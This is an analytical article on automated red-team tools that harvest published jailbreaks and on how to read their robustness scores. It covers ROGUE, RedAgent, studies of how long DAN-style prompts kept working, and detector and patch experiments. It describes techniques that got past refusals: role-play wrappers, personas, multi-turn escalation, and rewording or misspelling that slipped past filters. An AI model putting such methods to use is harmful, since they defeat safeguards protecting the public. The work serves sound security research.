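# Red-team agents that retrieve published jailbreaks: what they find and what their scores mean

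## Published jailbreaks and the agents that retrieve them

Developers train large language models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, such as those for help with malware or weapons. A jailbreak is an input written to get the model to answer such a request anyway. Many jailbreaks wrap a plain harmful request in something else, such as a role-play scene or a coded text, and one wrapper often works for many requests. People who find jailbreaks tend to share them on Reddit and X, in GitHub repositories and in papers, so anyone who looks can find a large number of them.

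Developers of security tools have started to automate the search for published jailbreaks. A retrieving attack generator is an agent (a program in which a language model chooses the next step) that searches public sources for jailbreaks, puts them in runnable form and tries them on a model. ROGUE, for example, collects jailbreaks from forums and repositories, while *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that turns research papers into attacks. Whether such a tool finds anything previously unknown, and how far to trust the robustness score it produces, depends a good deal on how one defines "new", "patched" and "success".

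### Why developers pay for attacks on their own models

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before somebody hostile does. Developers cannot train a model against an attack they have not thought of. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa et al., 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which complied with harmful requests in languages with little text online because its safety training had not covered those languages.

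Companies therefore pay outsiders to attack their models. Kahn's (2026) *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* reports that Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh firm, stress-tests unreleased models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its autumn 2026 contest offered $300,000 in prizes for a type of attack related to jailbreaking, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page or post that an AI agent will read. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many topics, on a system not yet released, according to its post *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

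One bypass can have far more serious consequences. According to Anthropic's June 30, 2026 post *Redeploying Fable 5*, Amazon researchers got its new model Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on June 12, three days after the model's release. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it took the model offline for everyone until July 1. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

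Human attackers are expensive and may be getting scarcer. In Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, clever contestants could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day. Models have become much more robust since, and the firm's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack them. An agent that reuses attacks others have already worked out is an obvious way to save labor.

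### Target, judge and attack success rate

The target is the model or deployed system under test. The distinction matters because a deployed system usually has filters around the model, and an attack may beat one and not the other. The judge is the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as a successful attack. Purpura and colleagues list the usual kinds: a keyword search, a trained classifier, a second language model, or a human reader.

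The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. If J is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then over N attempts

ASR = (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N) / N

and measured robustness is 1 − ASR. Say a tester makes ten attempts and the judge counts three successes. The ASR is 30% and the measured robustness 70%. Both numbers hold only for the attack pool, meaning the particular set of attacks that the tester ran.

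Even with the pool settled, the success rate depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per request. Suppose those ten attempts were two tries at each of five harmful requests, and the three successes fell on three different requests. The rate is then 30% per attempt and 60% per request. Published studies use both methods, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* how far apart the results can be. If a single try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A request with a 1% chance per try will therefore succeed at least once in 392 tries, the number of sampled answers behind one well-known result, about 98% of the time. The team also sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to an old Llama 2 model, 50 times each at a high randomness setting. At least one answer counted as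 a success for 83% of the requests. The best elaborate jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though with a somewhat different judge.

The judge also introduces error. Suppose that attacks on each of two targets truly succeed half the time. On the first target, the judge identifies 90% of the successful attacks but wrongly counts 30% of the failed ones as successes, so it reports an ASR of 60%. On the second, it identifies 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones, so it reports 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both targets, yet the second looks clearly safer. Chouldechova and colleagues use this case to argue that testers should report a judge's errors separately for each target, which they rarely do.

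People also disagree over what counts as a successful jailbreak. In June 2026 a researcher published outputs as proof of a Fable 5 jailbreak. According to Kovacs in SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. By that account, the attack failed under a strict definition of success, but a judge that only checks whether the model refused would have counted the Fable 5 outputs as successes.

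### Prompt, template and procedure

An agent that retrieves published jailbreaks can find prompts, templates or procedures. A prompt is a finished text that already contains a harmful request. A template is a text into which any request can be inserted. A procedure is a method for writing new texts. In a common design, an attacking language model rewrites its attempt in response to each refusal. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy of jailbreaks, also separates how an attack is generated from how the final prompt is worded.

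Jailbreak prompts, templates and procedures stop working at different rates because each gives defenders something different to recognize. A filter can block a known prompt by matching its text. A template carries a new request each time, but a filter can still recognize the unchanged text around the request. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, finds that most attacks still rely on human-designed strategies and reuse fixed patterns, which makes them easier to detect. A procedure has no fixed text to match, so it should keep working the longest.

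A published procedure for generating jailbreaks can still stop working. Some procedures use a model's internal numbers to search for strings of characters that break its refusals. The strings look like gibberish, and Purpura and colleagues note that filters commonly block them by measuring how improbable the text is. One such filter can block every prompt the method produces.

Procedures also differ in whether they adapt to the target. A fixed attack's text is settled before the target answers, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the target's answers or its known defenses. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sorts published methods roughly this way, from those that write a single prompt to those that revise after every reply. A forum post usually contains a prompt or a template and seldom the procedure behind it, so a tool that harvests the post gets only what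 the method had produced by the day it was posted.

### From a web page to a test result

Designs vary, but the work of a retrieving generator runs roughly as follows.

1. Search. The agent queries search engines and academic databases and watches chosen forums and repositories. Whatever sits in a private chat group or an unpublished report stays out of reach.
2. Extraction. A language model reads each page and separates the attack from the talk around it. It also has to work out whether the find is a prompt, a template or a procedure.
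3. Removal of duplicates. Popular jailbreaks circulate in dozens of slightly altered copies. The tool compares each find with what it already holds and drops the near-copies. A loose threshold makes the harvest look rich; a strict one may throw out a small change that mattered.
4. Conversion to runnable form. A prompt needs little work beyond swapping in the test request. A method from a paper needs code, and when engineers write it by hand, Fang and colleagues observe, a new attack can take weeks or months to enter a test suite. Their own agents copy templates word for word, since small deviations can change how an attack behaves.
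5. Trial. The tool sends the attack to the target, preferably several times, because the same input can draw a refusal once and an answer the next time.
6. Judging. The judge marks each answer, with all the difficulties above.
7. Storage. The tool files the attack with its source, date, target and result. Without the date and the exact version of the target, nobody can tell later whether a failed attack was always weak or had stopped working.

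Running attacks now takes little time and effort. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, from May 2026, describes an agent from the security firm Dreadnode that works from a ready-made catalog of public techniques instead of searching for them. One operator used it to run 674 attacks on Llama Scout, a mid-sized Meta model from 2025, in about three hours, and 85% of them succeeded by the agent's own scoring. Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5 both wrote the attacks and judged them. Dreadnode chose it because more heavily safeguarded models refuse to write attacks on sensitive subjects, which limits what such an agent can test. A person still has to go through the output and separate real weaknesses from the judge's mistakes.

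### What "new" can mean

Vendors usually count an attack as "new" if it is new to their tool's database. A jailbreak from 2023 therefore counts as new on the day the tool first stores it, whether or not it works on any model.

A test may also show for the first time that an attack works on this target. Even if the attack's text is old and widely known, the result is new information about this version of the system with these filters. This is often the finding that the system's owner values most.

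The most demanding sense of "novel" is unknown to the public. Retrieval alone cannot produce an attack that is novel in this sense, because anything a search finds is already public. Some generators combine or rewrite what they retrieve, and the result may be something nobody has published. In that case the novelty comes from the writing step, and a fair test would measure that step separately from the search. A search has the least to find where few attacks have been published, and Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who co-wrote the Dreadnode paper, told Help Net Security that skilled humans still do better on novel chains of exploits and on kinds of system with "limited prior attack history".

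A documented jailbreak that still works is not a minor finding, because everyone who has read the post can use it. In its draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity, Anthropic gives the full score for discoverability to a technique that is already public, and zero to one that a trusted reporter has kept confidential.

### What a patch covers

A patched attack is a published jailbreak that a given target now resists. The same attack can still work on other systems. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that nobody can centrally patch models whose weights are free to download. The developer has no way to update the copies people have already downloaded.

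The developer of a hosted system can retrain the model to refuse, or add filters that check its inputs or outputs. It can also act on accounts, by restricting who gets access and reviewing past use for signs of misuse. Anthropic lists classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring as layers of protection for Fable 5. Account measures do not change the model's answers, so a tester with an approved account may record a success that someone without one could not repeat.

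A patch can block a jailbreak's wording without blocking its method. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured this for six jailbreak strategies. They showed each defense one successful example of each strategy and had a language model write many similar ones to train on. They then tested the defenses on fresh attacks of the same form and on unseen variants, such as a coded request that used a different code. The best defense, a retrained input filter, cut the success rate by 99.6% on the familiar form and by 93.6% on the variants. Both reductions are large, but the share of the original success rate that remained was sixteen times as high for the variants (6.4% versus 0.4%). Filters built from text patterns did nearly as well on the familiar form, but their performance dropped much more on the variants.

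The same caution applies to Anthropic's repair of Fable 5. The company trained a new classifier that it says blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99% of cases, though it also stops more harmless coding requests. The figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would block a reworked version of that technique.

A published jailbreak may also remain unpatched. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item of December 5, reports a complaint from a security researcher who described several ways around the protections of Anthropic's chatbot in July. The researcher says that a jailbreak still works and that the company does not answer emails. This is only the researcher's account, but it is reason enough not to assume that an attack that has been public for five months no longer works.

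### Inflated and deflated scores

A robustness score is inflated when it is higher than the robustness a capable current attacker would find, and deflated when it is lower. Suppose the jailbreaks in a test pool succeed in 10% of attempts, for a measured robustness of 90%. If a capable current attacker would succeed in 40% with the same requests, number of tries and judge, the score is inflated by 30 points. If the two success rates were reversed, the score would be deflated by 30 points. Robustness is 100% minus the attack success rate, so an attack success rate that is too high means a deflated score.

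The definition only works for a specified attacker. Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to state what counts as success, which requests the attacker cares about, and what access and resources the attacker has. Without those details, there is no true value to compare a score with. The same measured robustness of 80% may be too high for a specialist with a week to work and too low for someone who pastes in the first template they find in a search.

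## How long public jailbreaks keep working: JailbreakHub and JailbreaksOverTime

A retrieved jailbreak is a useful test only if it could still have worked on the day someone ran it. The most detailed studies of how long jailbreaks keep working use examples from 2023, when people posted them openly on forums and prompt-sharing sites.

### The DAN prompts

In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, a college student posted a prompt on Reddit that had the chatbot play a character called DAN, short for "do anything now". According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023), some users found within days that the prompt no longer worked and suspected OpenAI of closing the loophole. The company declined to comment, though its technology chief had said that month that it was updating the model weekly. Reddit users changed the wording until the prompt worked again and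 posted the new versions as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. DAN 5.0 appeared on February 4, 2023, and DAN 6.0 three days later. Vice reported that OpenAI seemed to have added more filters within days.

All of this rests on users' impressions, and some of the reported deaths may have been bad luck on a single try.

### Where the prompts circulated

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) recorded jailbreaks more systematically in *Do Anything Now*. Their dataset, JailbreakHub, contains 1,405 jailbreak prompts from December 2022 to December 2023, drawn from Reddit, the chat service Discord, prompt-sharing websites and existing datasets.

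The team grouped similar prompts into 131 clusters, which it called "communities". About 91% of the clusters had fewer than nine prompts, and these circulated for 42 days on average, compared with 208 days for the 11 larger clusters. The cluster around the original DAN prompt circulated from January 8 to October 11, 2023, and Shen and colleagues suggest that repeated patching may have ended it. But people can keep sharing a prompt after it stops working, so these figures measure circulation and are only weak evidence of effectiveness.

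Most contributors were amateurs, and 79% of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once. Another 28 accounts kept improving and sharing prompts for over 100 days, averaging about nine prompts each. The most prolific account, on Discord, shared 36 prompts over 250 days and switched from targeting GPT-3.5 to targeting GPT-4 and Google's Bard as those models came out.

Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied most of the new jailbreaks. From September, websites such as FlowGPT, where users upload and tag prompts, supplied more than 75%. Such sites are convenient for an automated search, but prompts used to reach them an average of 23 days after first appearing on Reddit or Discord. One cluster took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users asked one another to keep it off public platforms.

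A jailbreak may have been public before the date a collector first saw it. For example, JailbreakHub's first DAN prompt is from January 8, but the student had posted the original in December.

### Three versions of GPT-3.5

To test whether the prompts still worked after updates, Shen and colleagues took five from each of the 11 large clusters, including the earliest and the latest. They combined each prompt with 390 questions on 13 topics that OpenAI's rules restricted and asked every question five times, for a total of 107,250 attempts. They ran the same prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5 from different dates.

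| Version (2023) | Success with no jailbreak | Average success of the 55 prompts | Success of the best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 13 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 6 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The first column is high because the topics include legal advice and political lobbying, where the model often answered without any trick.

The June update barely reduced the prompts' success, but by November most of them had failed. There was no version in between, so the drop could have come at any point over nearly five months. The June result also seems inconsistent with the reports of DAN prompts failing within days. One likely reason is that the Reddit users were using ChatGPT itself, which OpenAI kept changing, while the researchers tested fixed versions that OpenAI offered to developers.

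By November, a question was less likely to get an answer with a jailbreak than without one. GPT-3.5 refused to add one and one when the question appeared inside a blocked prompt. Shen and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had probably added an undisclosed safeguard, and the arithmetic test suggests that the safeguard responded to the jailbreak text rather than the request inside it.

Light rewording or deliberate misspelling easily gets around such a safeguard. These changes raised the average success rate from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method, and the best prompt's rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. A tool that replays only the stored text would have recorded many of these attacks as patched even though a slightly altered copy still worked.

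Obscure prompts also deserve a look. The team tested 129 prompts from the smaller clusters, and their average success fell from 64.4% in March to 16.2% in November. Three of them still succeeded more than 80% of the time. A search that collects only the most popular jailbreaks would probably have missed those three. (These are results for a 2023 model, and fixed templates have a much harder time against the leading models of 2026.)

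### A stream of attacks rebuilt from votes

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, tried to reconstruct how the mix of attacks changes from week to week, which three versions of one model cannot show. They used votes on JailbreakChat, a website that Alex Albert, then a computer science student, set up in early 2023. Metz (2023) reports in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* that visitors could add jailbreaks, try other people's and vote them up or down according to how well they worked.

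Piet and colleagues recovered 188 archived copies of the site's vote counts, from February 26 to December 27, 2023, and filled in the days between. They kept 76 jailbreaks, all of them templates. A jailbreak entered the stream on the day its net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) peaked. The team then simulated two kinds of user. A novice picks from the jailbreaks that are popular overall, and an experienced user picks from those that are rising. If jailbreak *i* has v_i net votes, then

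P(novice picks i) = v_i / (v_1 + … + v_m)

P(experienced user picks i) = v′_i / (v′_1 + … + v′_m)

where v′_i is the rate at which its net votes are growing, and any negative value counts as zero. Say jailbreak A has 300 net votes and gains 2 a day, while B has 100 and gains 8. The novice picks A 75% of the time. The experienced user picks B 80% of the time.

The researchers got 3,000 attacks by drawing ten users a day, each equally likely to be a novice or experienced. They added 900 jailbreaks from JailbreakHub, which they had relabeled because many of its entries were single-purpose role-play or not jailbreaks at all. They gave nearly every attack its own harmful request and mixed in 19,650 harmless prompts from a log of real chatbot conversations.

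JailbreaksOverTime used this stream to test a detector, a small language model that flags jailbreaks before they reach the chatbot. The detector was trained on the first month of data and then not updated. Over the next nine months, the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. A miss means only that the attack got past the detector, not that the chatbot answered.

I don't think the 5.5% measures how fast real attacks change. Votes record what visitors to one site thought of a prompt, which is a loose guide to how often anyone used it, and the even split between novices and experts is an assumption. Because vote totals accumulate, the novice half of the stream is bound to change slowly. The 3,000 draws also come from only 76 wrappers, so the detector processed each one about 40 times on average. Shen and colleagues report that JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023. If so,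 much of the later change must come from votes shifting among old prompts.

The most serious gap in the simulation is that Piet and colleagues assume attackers either do not know about the detector or do not adapt to it. An attacker who could see which prompts got through would probably beat a fixed detector faster than in the simulation. The simulation also leaves out long conversations and machine-written attacks.

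### Retraining on its own labels, and watching for the unfamiliar

Retraining the detector every week is the obvious remedy, but paying people to label all the new traffic is expensive. Piet and colleagues instead had the detector label each week's prompts itself, treated those labels as correct, and retrained it on all the data so far. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, the fixed detector caught 95.8% of attacks over the whole period. The one retrained on its own labels caught 99.7%, the same share as a detector given correct labels every week.

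The benefit of self-labeling depends on an accurate initial detector and on jailbreaks changing slowly. With one week of human labels instead of a month, and retraining once a month, the self-labeled detector caught 95.6% of attacks at a 0.3% false alarm rate, compared with 95.5% for a detector that was never retrained. Retraining on only the half of the data that the detector was least sure about didn't help either.

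Self-labeling also fails on attacks unlike anything the detector has seen, because it files them as harmless and then trains on the mistake. For those the team built a second system, which looks at what a prompt does:

1. It picks out prompts that drew a harmful answer.
2. A language model separates the wrapper from the request.
3. The system puts ten other harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm, into the same wrapper and sends them to a small model.
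4. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, it reports a jailbreak.

This is close to what a retrieving attack generator does with a forum post, except that the material comes from the service's own traffic.

On the main stream, the monitor did worse than the retrained detector. It caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers and 81.5% of all attempts, with false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts. At that rate, a service with a million harmless prompts a day would get 10,000 false alarms, so the monitor is better suited to flagging prompts for human analysts than to blocking them automatically. The monitor did better than the retrained detector on two families of machine-written attacks that were absent from the stream. Among the attacks that produced harmful answers, it caught 79% of one family and 51% of the other, compared with 14% and 10% for the retrained detector.

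### Testing a quick patch

Catching a new jailbreak helps only if the developer can then block similar ones. Peng and colleagues retrained a filter using one observed example of each attack, and most of the benefit came from adding machine-written imitations. When they trained the filter on the observed jailbreaks alone, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time across familiar forms and variants. With up to 1,000 imitations of each strategy, the success rate fell to about 1.3%.

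They consider quick patching enough only if the developer notices the jailbreak and updates the system before many people exploit it, and if no single failure would be catastrophic. Quick patching makes sense against somebody who needs weeks of help from a model, but it comes too late if one answer can do the damage.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer might test such a scheme. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. The hypothetical company in this one collects jailbreaks from its own monitoring, the internet and a bounty program, and updates its models and filters every 24 hours. Its testers may search the web and even buy jailbreaks, as a real attacker could. If the estimated risk is heading over the limit, the company has one month to fix the safeguards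 or restrict access. In an example simulation, risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, which leaves time to act. Clymer and colleagues concede that a month would be far too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

A daily patch is hard to test because a tester who finds a universal jailbreak can get through the whole list of harmful requests in an afternoon, before any patch arrives, while the attacker in this scenario can use only a few answers a day. So the company also patches after a set number of successful requests, three in the example. Testers may also find very few jailbreaks, leaving little to measure. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest editing each jailbreak into many variants and giving each variant to a different tester, so that one discovery provides many trials of the patching process. I think this design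 is sensible, particularly because testers may submit any input and so can keep rewriting after a patch, but it is a proposal with no results.

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) report measurements for a different kind of patch. To make small open models refuse, they adjusted the models' internal activity at run time. For each request that a model had answered but should have refused, they wrote 19 harmful variants, mostly paraphrases, with some translations and changes of spelling or punctuation. They also wrote ten harmless prompts that shared the original request's structure or its alarming words.

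Before patching, the four main models refused between 18% and 40% of the originals and variants. Afterwards they refused between 58.5% and 95.6%, depending on the model and the method. Some of these gains came with many more refusals of harmless prompts. One method got Google's Gemma 4B to refuse 87% of the harmful set, but the share of harmless neighbors it answered fell from 99% to 28%. With another method, the same model refused almost as much of the harmful set and still answered 87% of the harmless prompts.

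A general test of knowledge can miss this damage. After one patch to Llama 8B, the model's score on such a test fell by 0.07 points, while the share of harmless near-copies it answered fell by 26 points. Testing a patch therefore requires harmless near-copies as well as harmful ones. The collection includes harmful requests with no wrapper, so it is weaker evidence of whether a patch would hold against a reworked role-play template.

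### When a retrieved attack is still live

A published jailbreak still works if it is tested before the patch. Suppose people publish jailbreaks at a steady rate and a tool samples evenly from the past year. About 8% of the sampled jailbreaks still work if patches come 30 days after publication, and about 41% if they come after 150 days.

Now suppose that live attacks succeed half the time and patched ones never do. The tool would measure robustness at 96% for the first target and 79% for the second. Some of that difference reflects better protection, since the quicker developer's users are exposed for less time. But both scores greatly overstate robustness against an attacker who uses a jailbreak posted that morning, because that attacker succeeds half the time against either target.

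A red-team tool that monitored only prompt-sharing sites in 2023 would have found a typical jailbreak about three weeks after it appeared on Reddit or Discord. Coding a paper's method by hand adds further delay. The delay hardly matters for a model that nobody updates, but if a company reads the same forums and patches its model daily, the tool would mostly test jailbreaks that the company has already fixed.

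A tester can check whether an update stopped a retrieved attack by also running it on an older, frozen version of the target, much as Shen and colleagues did with GPT-3.5. If the attack works on the old version but fails on the new one, the update probably stopped it, and trying a few reworded copies on the new version will show how much the fix covers. If it fails on both, it may never have worked.

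## ROGUE: collecting jailbreaks from forums and repositories

A tool that watches the web continuously could, in principle, try a jailbreak before the developer patches it. ROGUE is the most literal attempt to do this. It began as an entry in the *Web Data UNLOCKED Hackathon* (2026), a programming contest that Bright Data and the event platform lablab.ai held in late May. Bright Data sells tools for collecting data from websites. According to the contest entry, when a jailbreak appears on Reddit, ROGUE tries it on a customer's chatbot "minutes later".

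ROGUE's performance figures come from its own website, which advertises both the tool and Bright Data. ROGUE was entered in a contest that required contestants to use at least one Bright Data product and gave them $250 in credits. It uses all five of the company's products. The judges scored entries on their use of technology, presentation, business value and originality, but not on whether their measurements were accurate.

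### Nineteen sources and five cheap models

ROGUE monitors four Reddit forums, four accounts or threads on X, four GitHub repositories, two feeds of new research papers and several smaller sources, including JailbreakChat, the voting site that apparently stopped updating in 2023. PyPI (2026), the public library of Python software, lists a June 27 release of ROGUE with "15+" sources.

ROGUE tests each jailbreak it collects on several deployment set-ups, each combining a model with an operator's standing instructions and any tools the model can use. A language model judges the answers, and customers get a daily report of what has changed. Each finding comes with a 95% confidence interval, which many commercial tools don't provide.

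The website lists 402 attacks, eight set-ups and 11,097 judged trials. It also states that every attack ran at least five times on every set-up, which would take at least 16,080 trials. Five runs of each attack on five set-ups would take only 10,050, and another part of the website describes a panel of five, so the other three were probably tested much less.

The published results cover five small or cheap models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small 4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4 Nano. Many companies run their chatbots on such models, so the results have some practical use, but they are weak evidence about the best-defended systems.

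### A search budget that rewards "novel" finds

Web searches cost money, and ROGUE decides which ones to repeat with a bandit algorithm. The name comes from slot machines: a gambler has to choose between the machine that has paid best so far and one that might pay better. ROGUE has about 36 search queries to choose from and scores each one as

yield = "novel" attacks found / dollars paid to Bright Data

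At each harvest it runs the ten queries with the highest yield and one picked at random. About nine times in ten, then, it repeats what has paid off before. A particular query outside the top ten has at best a 1 in 26 chance of getting the random slot, so on average it waits 26 harvests or more for its turn. (ROGUE has separate scrapers for the Reddit forums and X accounts on its list, so the wait affects mainly the wider search.)

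The website never defines "novel". Its closest statement is a promise that customers will stop paying for queries that no longer "surface anything new". "Novel" most likely means new to ROGUE's own database, which is the weakest of the possible senses.

ROGUE's best query is labeled as a GitHub search for the work of Pliny, a pseudonymous jailbreaker whose public collection is among the best known. The website lists this query at 6,000 novel attacks per dollar, though the whole database holds only 402. The figure must come from dividing a few finds by a very small cost. A search that cost 0.15 cents and returned nine new entries would score 6,000, but further searches could not sustain that rate for a whole dollar.

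Counting entries is close to useless as a measure of discovery, because a search that lands on a famous collection gets credit for many entries, while one that finds an unknown technique in an obscure thread gets credit for only one. The second-best query is for a named attack from the research literature, and the third is a search of OpenAI's own blog. Attacks found on that blog are especially likely to be patched on OpenAI's models, since the company presumably knows about them.

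The reward for copying should fade, because an entry is new to the database only once. How quickly it fades depends on how the tool calculates a query's yield. Suppose it averages over the query's whole history, and a query finds nine attacks on its first run and none on the next nine. Its average is still 0.9 per run, so it ranks above a query that costs the same and finds one truly new jailbreak every other run. ROGUE's starting yields date from May 27, six days before its live searches began. The database was presumably almost empty then, so nearly everything would have counted as new.

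A more useful reward would count a retrieved jailbreak only if it worked on the current target and used a different method from the attacks already stored. That takes more work, since the tool has to run the attack before it can score the search. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, 2026) used a bandit to choose among jailbreaks instead of searches, and reported average success rates as high as 97% over 15 open-weight models. Such a bandit favors attacks that work, but it could also achieve a high success rate without finding any previously unknown attacks.

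### What happened when ROGUE changed the attacks

ROGUE also alters the jailbreaks it collects and tests them again. In one test, it rewrites each attack in the voice of a persona, such as a researcher or a compliance officer. In another, it takes attacks that a model refused and spreads them over three conversation turns, with a harmless opening. In a third, it only rewords the refused attacks, keeping their meaning.

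| Model | Persona added (change in breach rate) | Three-turn version (change in breach rate) | Plain rewording (blocked attacks that got through) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +24 points | +18 points | 0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0 | +15 points | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0 | +14 points | 0% |
| Claude Haiku | 0 | +2 points | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0 | +1 point | 0% |

The persona result comes entirely from one of the five models, Llama 3.1 8B, which dates from 2024. Its breach rate rose from 16% to 40%.

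The three-turn result is broader, but part of it may come from giving the attacker three tries. Llama's breach rate was 4% at the first turn and 23% by the third. If a breach at any turn counts, three independent tries at 4% would reach 11.5% without any escalation. Running the original attack three times would show how much the conversation itself adds. Older evidence suggests that it adds something. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), people who attacked over several turns had success rates 19% to 65% higher than a combination of automated attacks on a standard set of harmful requests.

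ROGUE's website presents the zero successes for reworded attacks as a sign that the models' defenses do not depend on exact wording. That may be right, but there are other possible explanations. Many of the harvested attacks may never have worked on these models, in which case there was no earlier success for rewording to restore. Rewording can also remove the odd phrasing or layout that made a jailbreak work. The website doesn't give the number of reworded attacks, and a small sample would leave the true success rate uncertain. After zero successes in 30 tries, for example, it could still be nearly 10%. By contrast, light rewording made many blocked prompts work again on GPT-3.5 in November 2023.

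In a fourth test, an attacking model reads each refusal and revises its attempt. ROGUE reports an average of 0.27 revisions to break the weakest set-up. Revisions come in whole numbers, so at least 73% of those successes must have needed none. We can infer from this average that the set-up is weak, but almost nothing about how well the others resist an adaptive attacker.

The website also lets visitors add these effects together for a chosen model. It labels the total an upper bound, but the combined effect could be larger, because a persona and a three-turn conversation might succeed together where each fails alone.

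Taken at face value, the results mean that replaying harvested text unchanged would have made three of the five models look safer than they are. The additional breaches came after ROGUE rewrote the attacks. ROGUE doesn't show whether the harvested text contributed to those breaches, because it reports no test that applies the same persona or the same three turns to a harmful request without a jailbreak from the web. If such requests worked equally well, the customer could skip the harvest.

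### Storing strategies instead of texts

*RedAgent* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an older system, kept the ideas behind published jailbreaks but wrote new text for every attempt. It drew 45 strategies from technical reports and from templates circulating online. GPT-4 summarized each report into a description and an example. It then compared each template with the strategies already collected, adding the template as another example if it matched one and writing up a new strategy if it didn't.

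The team sorted the strategies by how much an attacker could change them. Static templates allow only small edits. Syntax-based techniques apply a fixed operation, such as splitting words. Persuasive techniques can take a different form for every request. During an attack, one model chose a strategy, a second wrote the prompt, and a third scored the answer and recorded what had worked.

Xu and colleagues compared RedAgent with GPTFuzzer, which makes variations on human-written templates, and with PAIR, in which an attacking model revises its prompt after each refusal without a library of strategies. Each method had up to 40 queries for each of 50 harmful requests, and people checked the results. These are the percentages of requests that each method eventually got answered:

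| Target | GPTFuzzer | PAIR | RedAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Llama 2 7B | 62 | 46 | 92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50 | 64 | 96 |
| GPT-4 | 12 | 74 | 100 |
| Gemini Pro | 98 | 94 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 38 | 74 |

Templates worked very well where they hadn't been blocked. On Vicuna, GPTFuzzer needed only 1.2 queries per success, compared with 2.7 for RedAgent. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same approach failed on every request, so a tester with only the templates would have measured Claude's robustness at 100%. RedAgent, working from published strategies, succeeded on 74% of requests.

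These targets are long out of date, and the success rates should not be applied to current models. The gap between the methods is still useful, though the collected strategies may not explain all of it. RedAgent also stores its own successful attacks. With no memory entries, it got answers to 60% of the requests on GPT-3.5, about the same as PAIR. This rose to 92% with 25 entries but fell to 72% with 50, perhaps because the planning model had too much text to process.

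RedAgent did not need most of its collection either. One strategy, misrepresentation, accounted for 58.7% of the successes on GPT-4, and the top five strategies accounted for more than half on each model. Xu and colleagues describe their results as 290 "novel jailbreak cases". The strategies were already public, so only the wording and the fact that they worked on those models were new.

### Picking from a catalog

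Dreadnode's agent, the one tested on Llama Scout, uses a catalog of attacks and doesn't watch the web either. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a catalog of more than 45 attack methods and 450 "transforms", which disguise a request, for example by translating or encoding it. An operator states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent picks methods and transforms, then writes and runs the code.

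The Llama Scout test used little of this catalog. The agent tried 68 harmful or discriminatory requests with three methods, all of which adapt to the target's answers, and with four transforms or none. Each "attack" was therefore a series of about 11 attempts on average. Dheekonda and colleagues did not compare the agent's choices with those of an expert, so we can't tell from this test whether it chose well.

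The reported success rate of 85% also needs a closer look. The paper's results divide the 674 attacks into 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. Full jailbreaks make up 59.5% of the total, and adding the partial ones brings it to 62.5%. The 85% matches a different count, of 573 "findings", which include 152 of low severity. Subtract those and exactly 421 remain, the number of full and partial jailbreaks together. It seems, then, that the headline rate counts 152 answers that the same results class as refusals. Measured robustness is 15% by the headline and 40.5% if only full jailbreaks count. Both figures also depend on the attacking model's own judgment. (The paper identifies that model as Kimi K2, not Kimi 2.5.)

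Two of the individual methods have success rates of 100%, and the third has a rate of 96%. These rates cannot average to the overall 85%, so they probably measure something else, such as the share of requests that a method got answered at least once.

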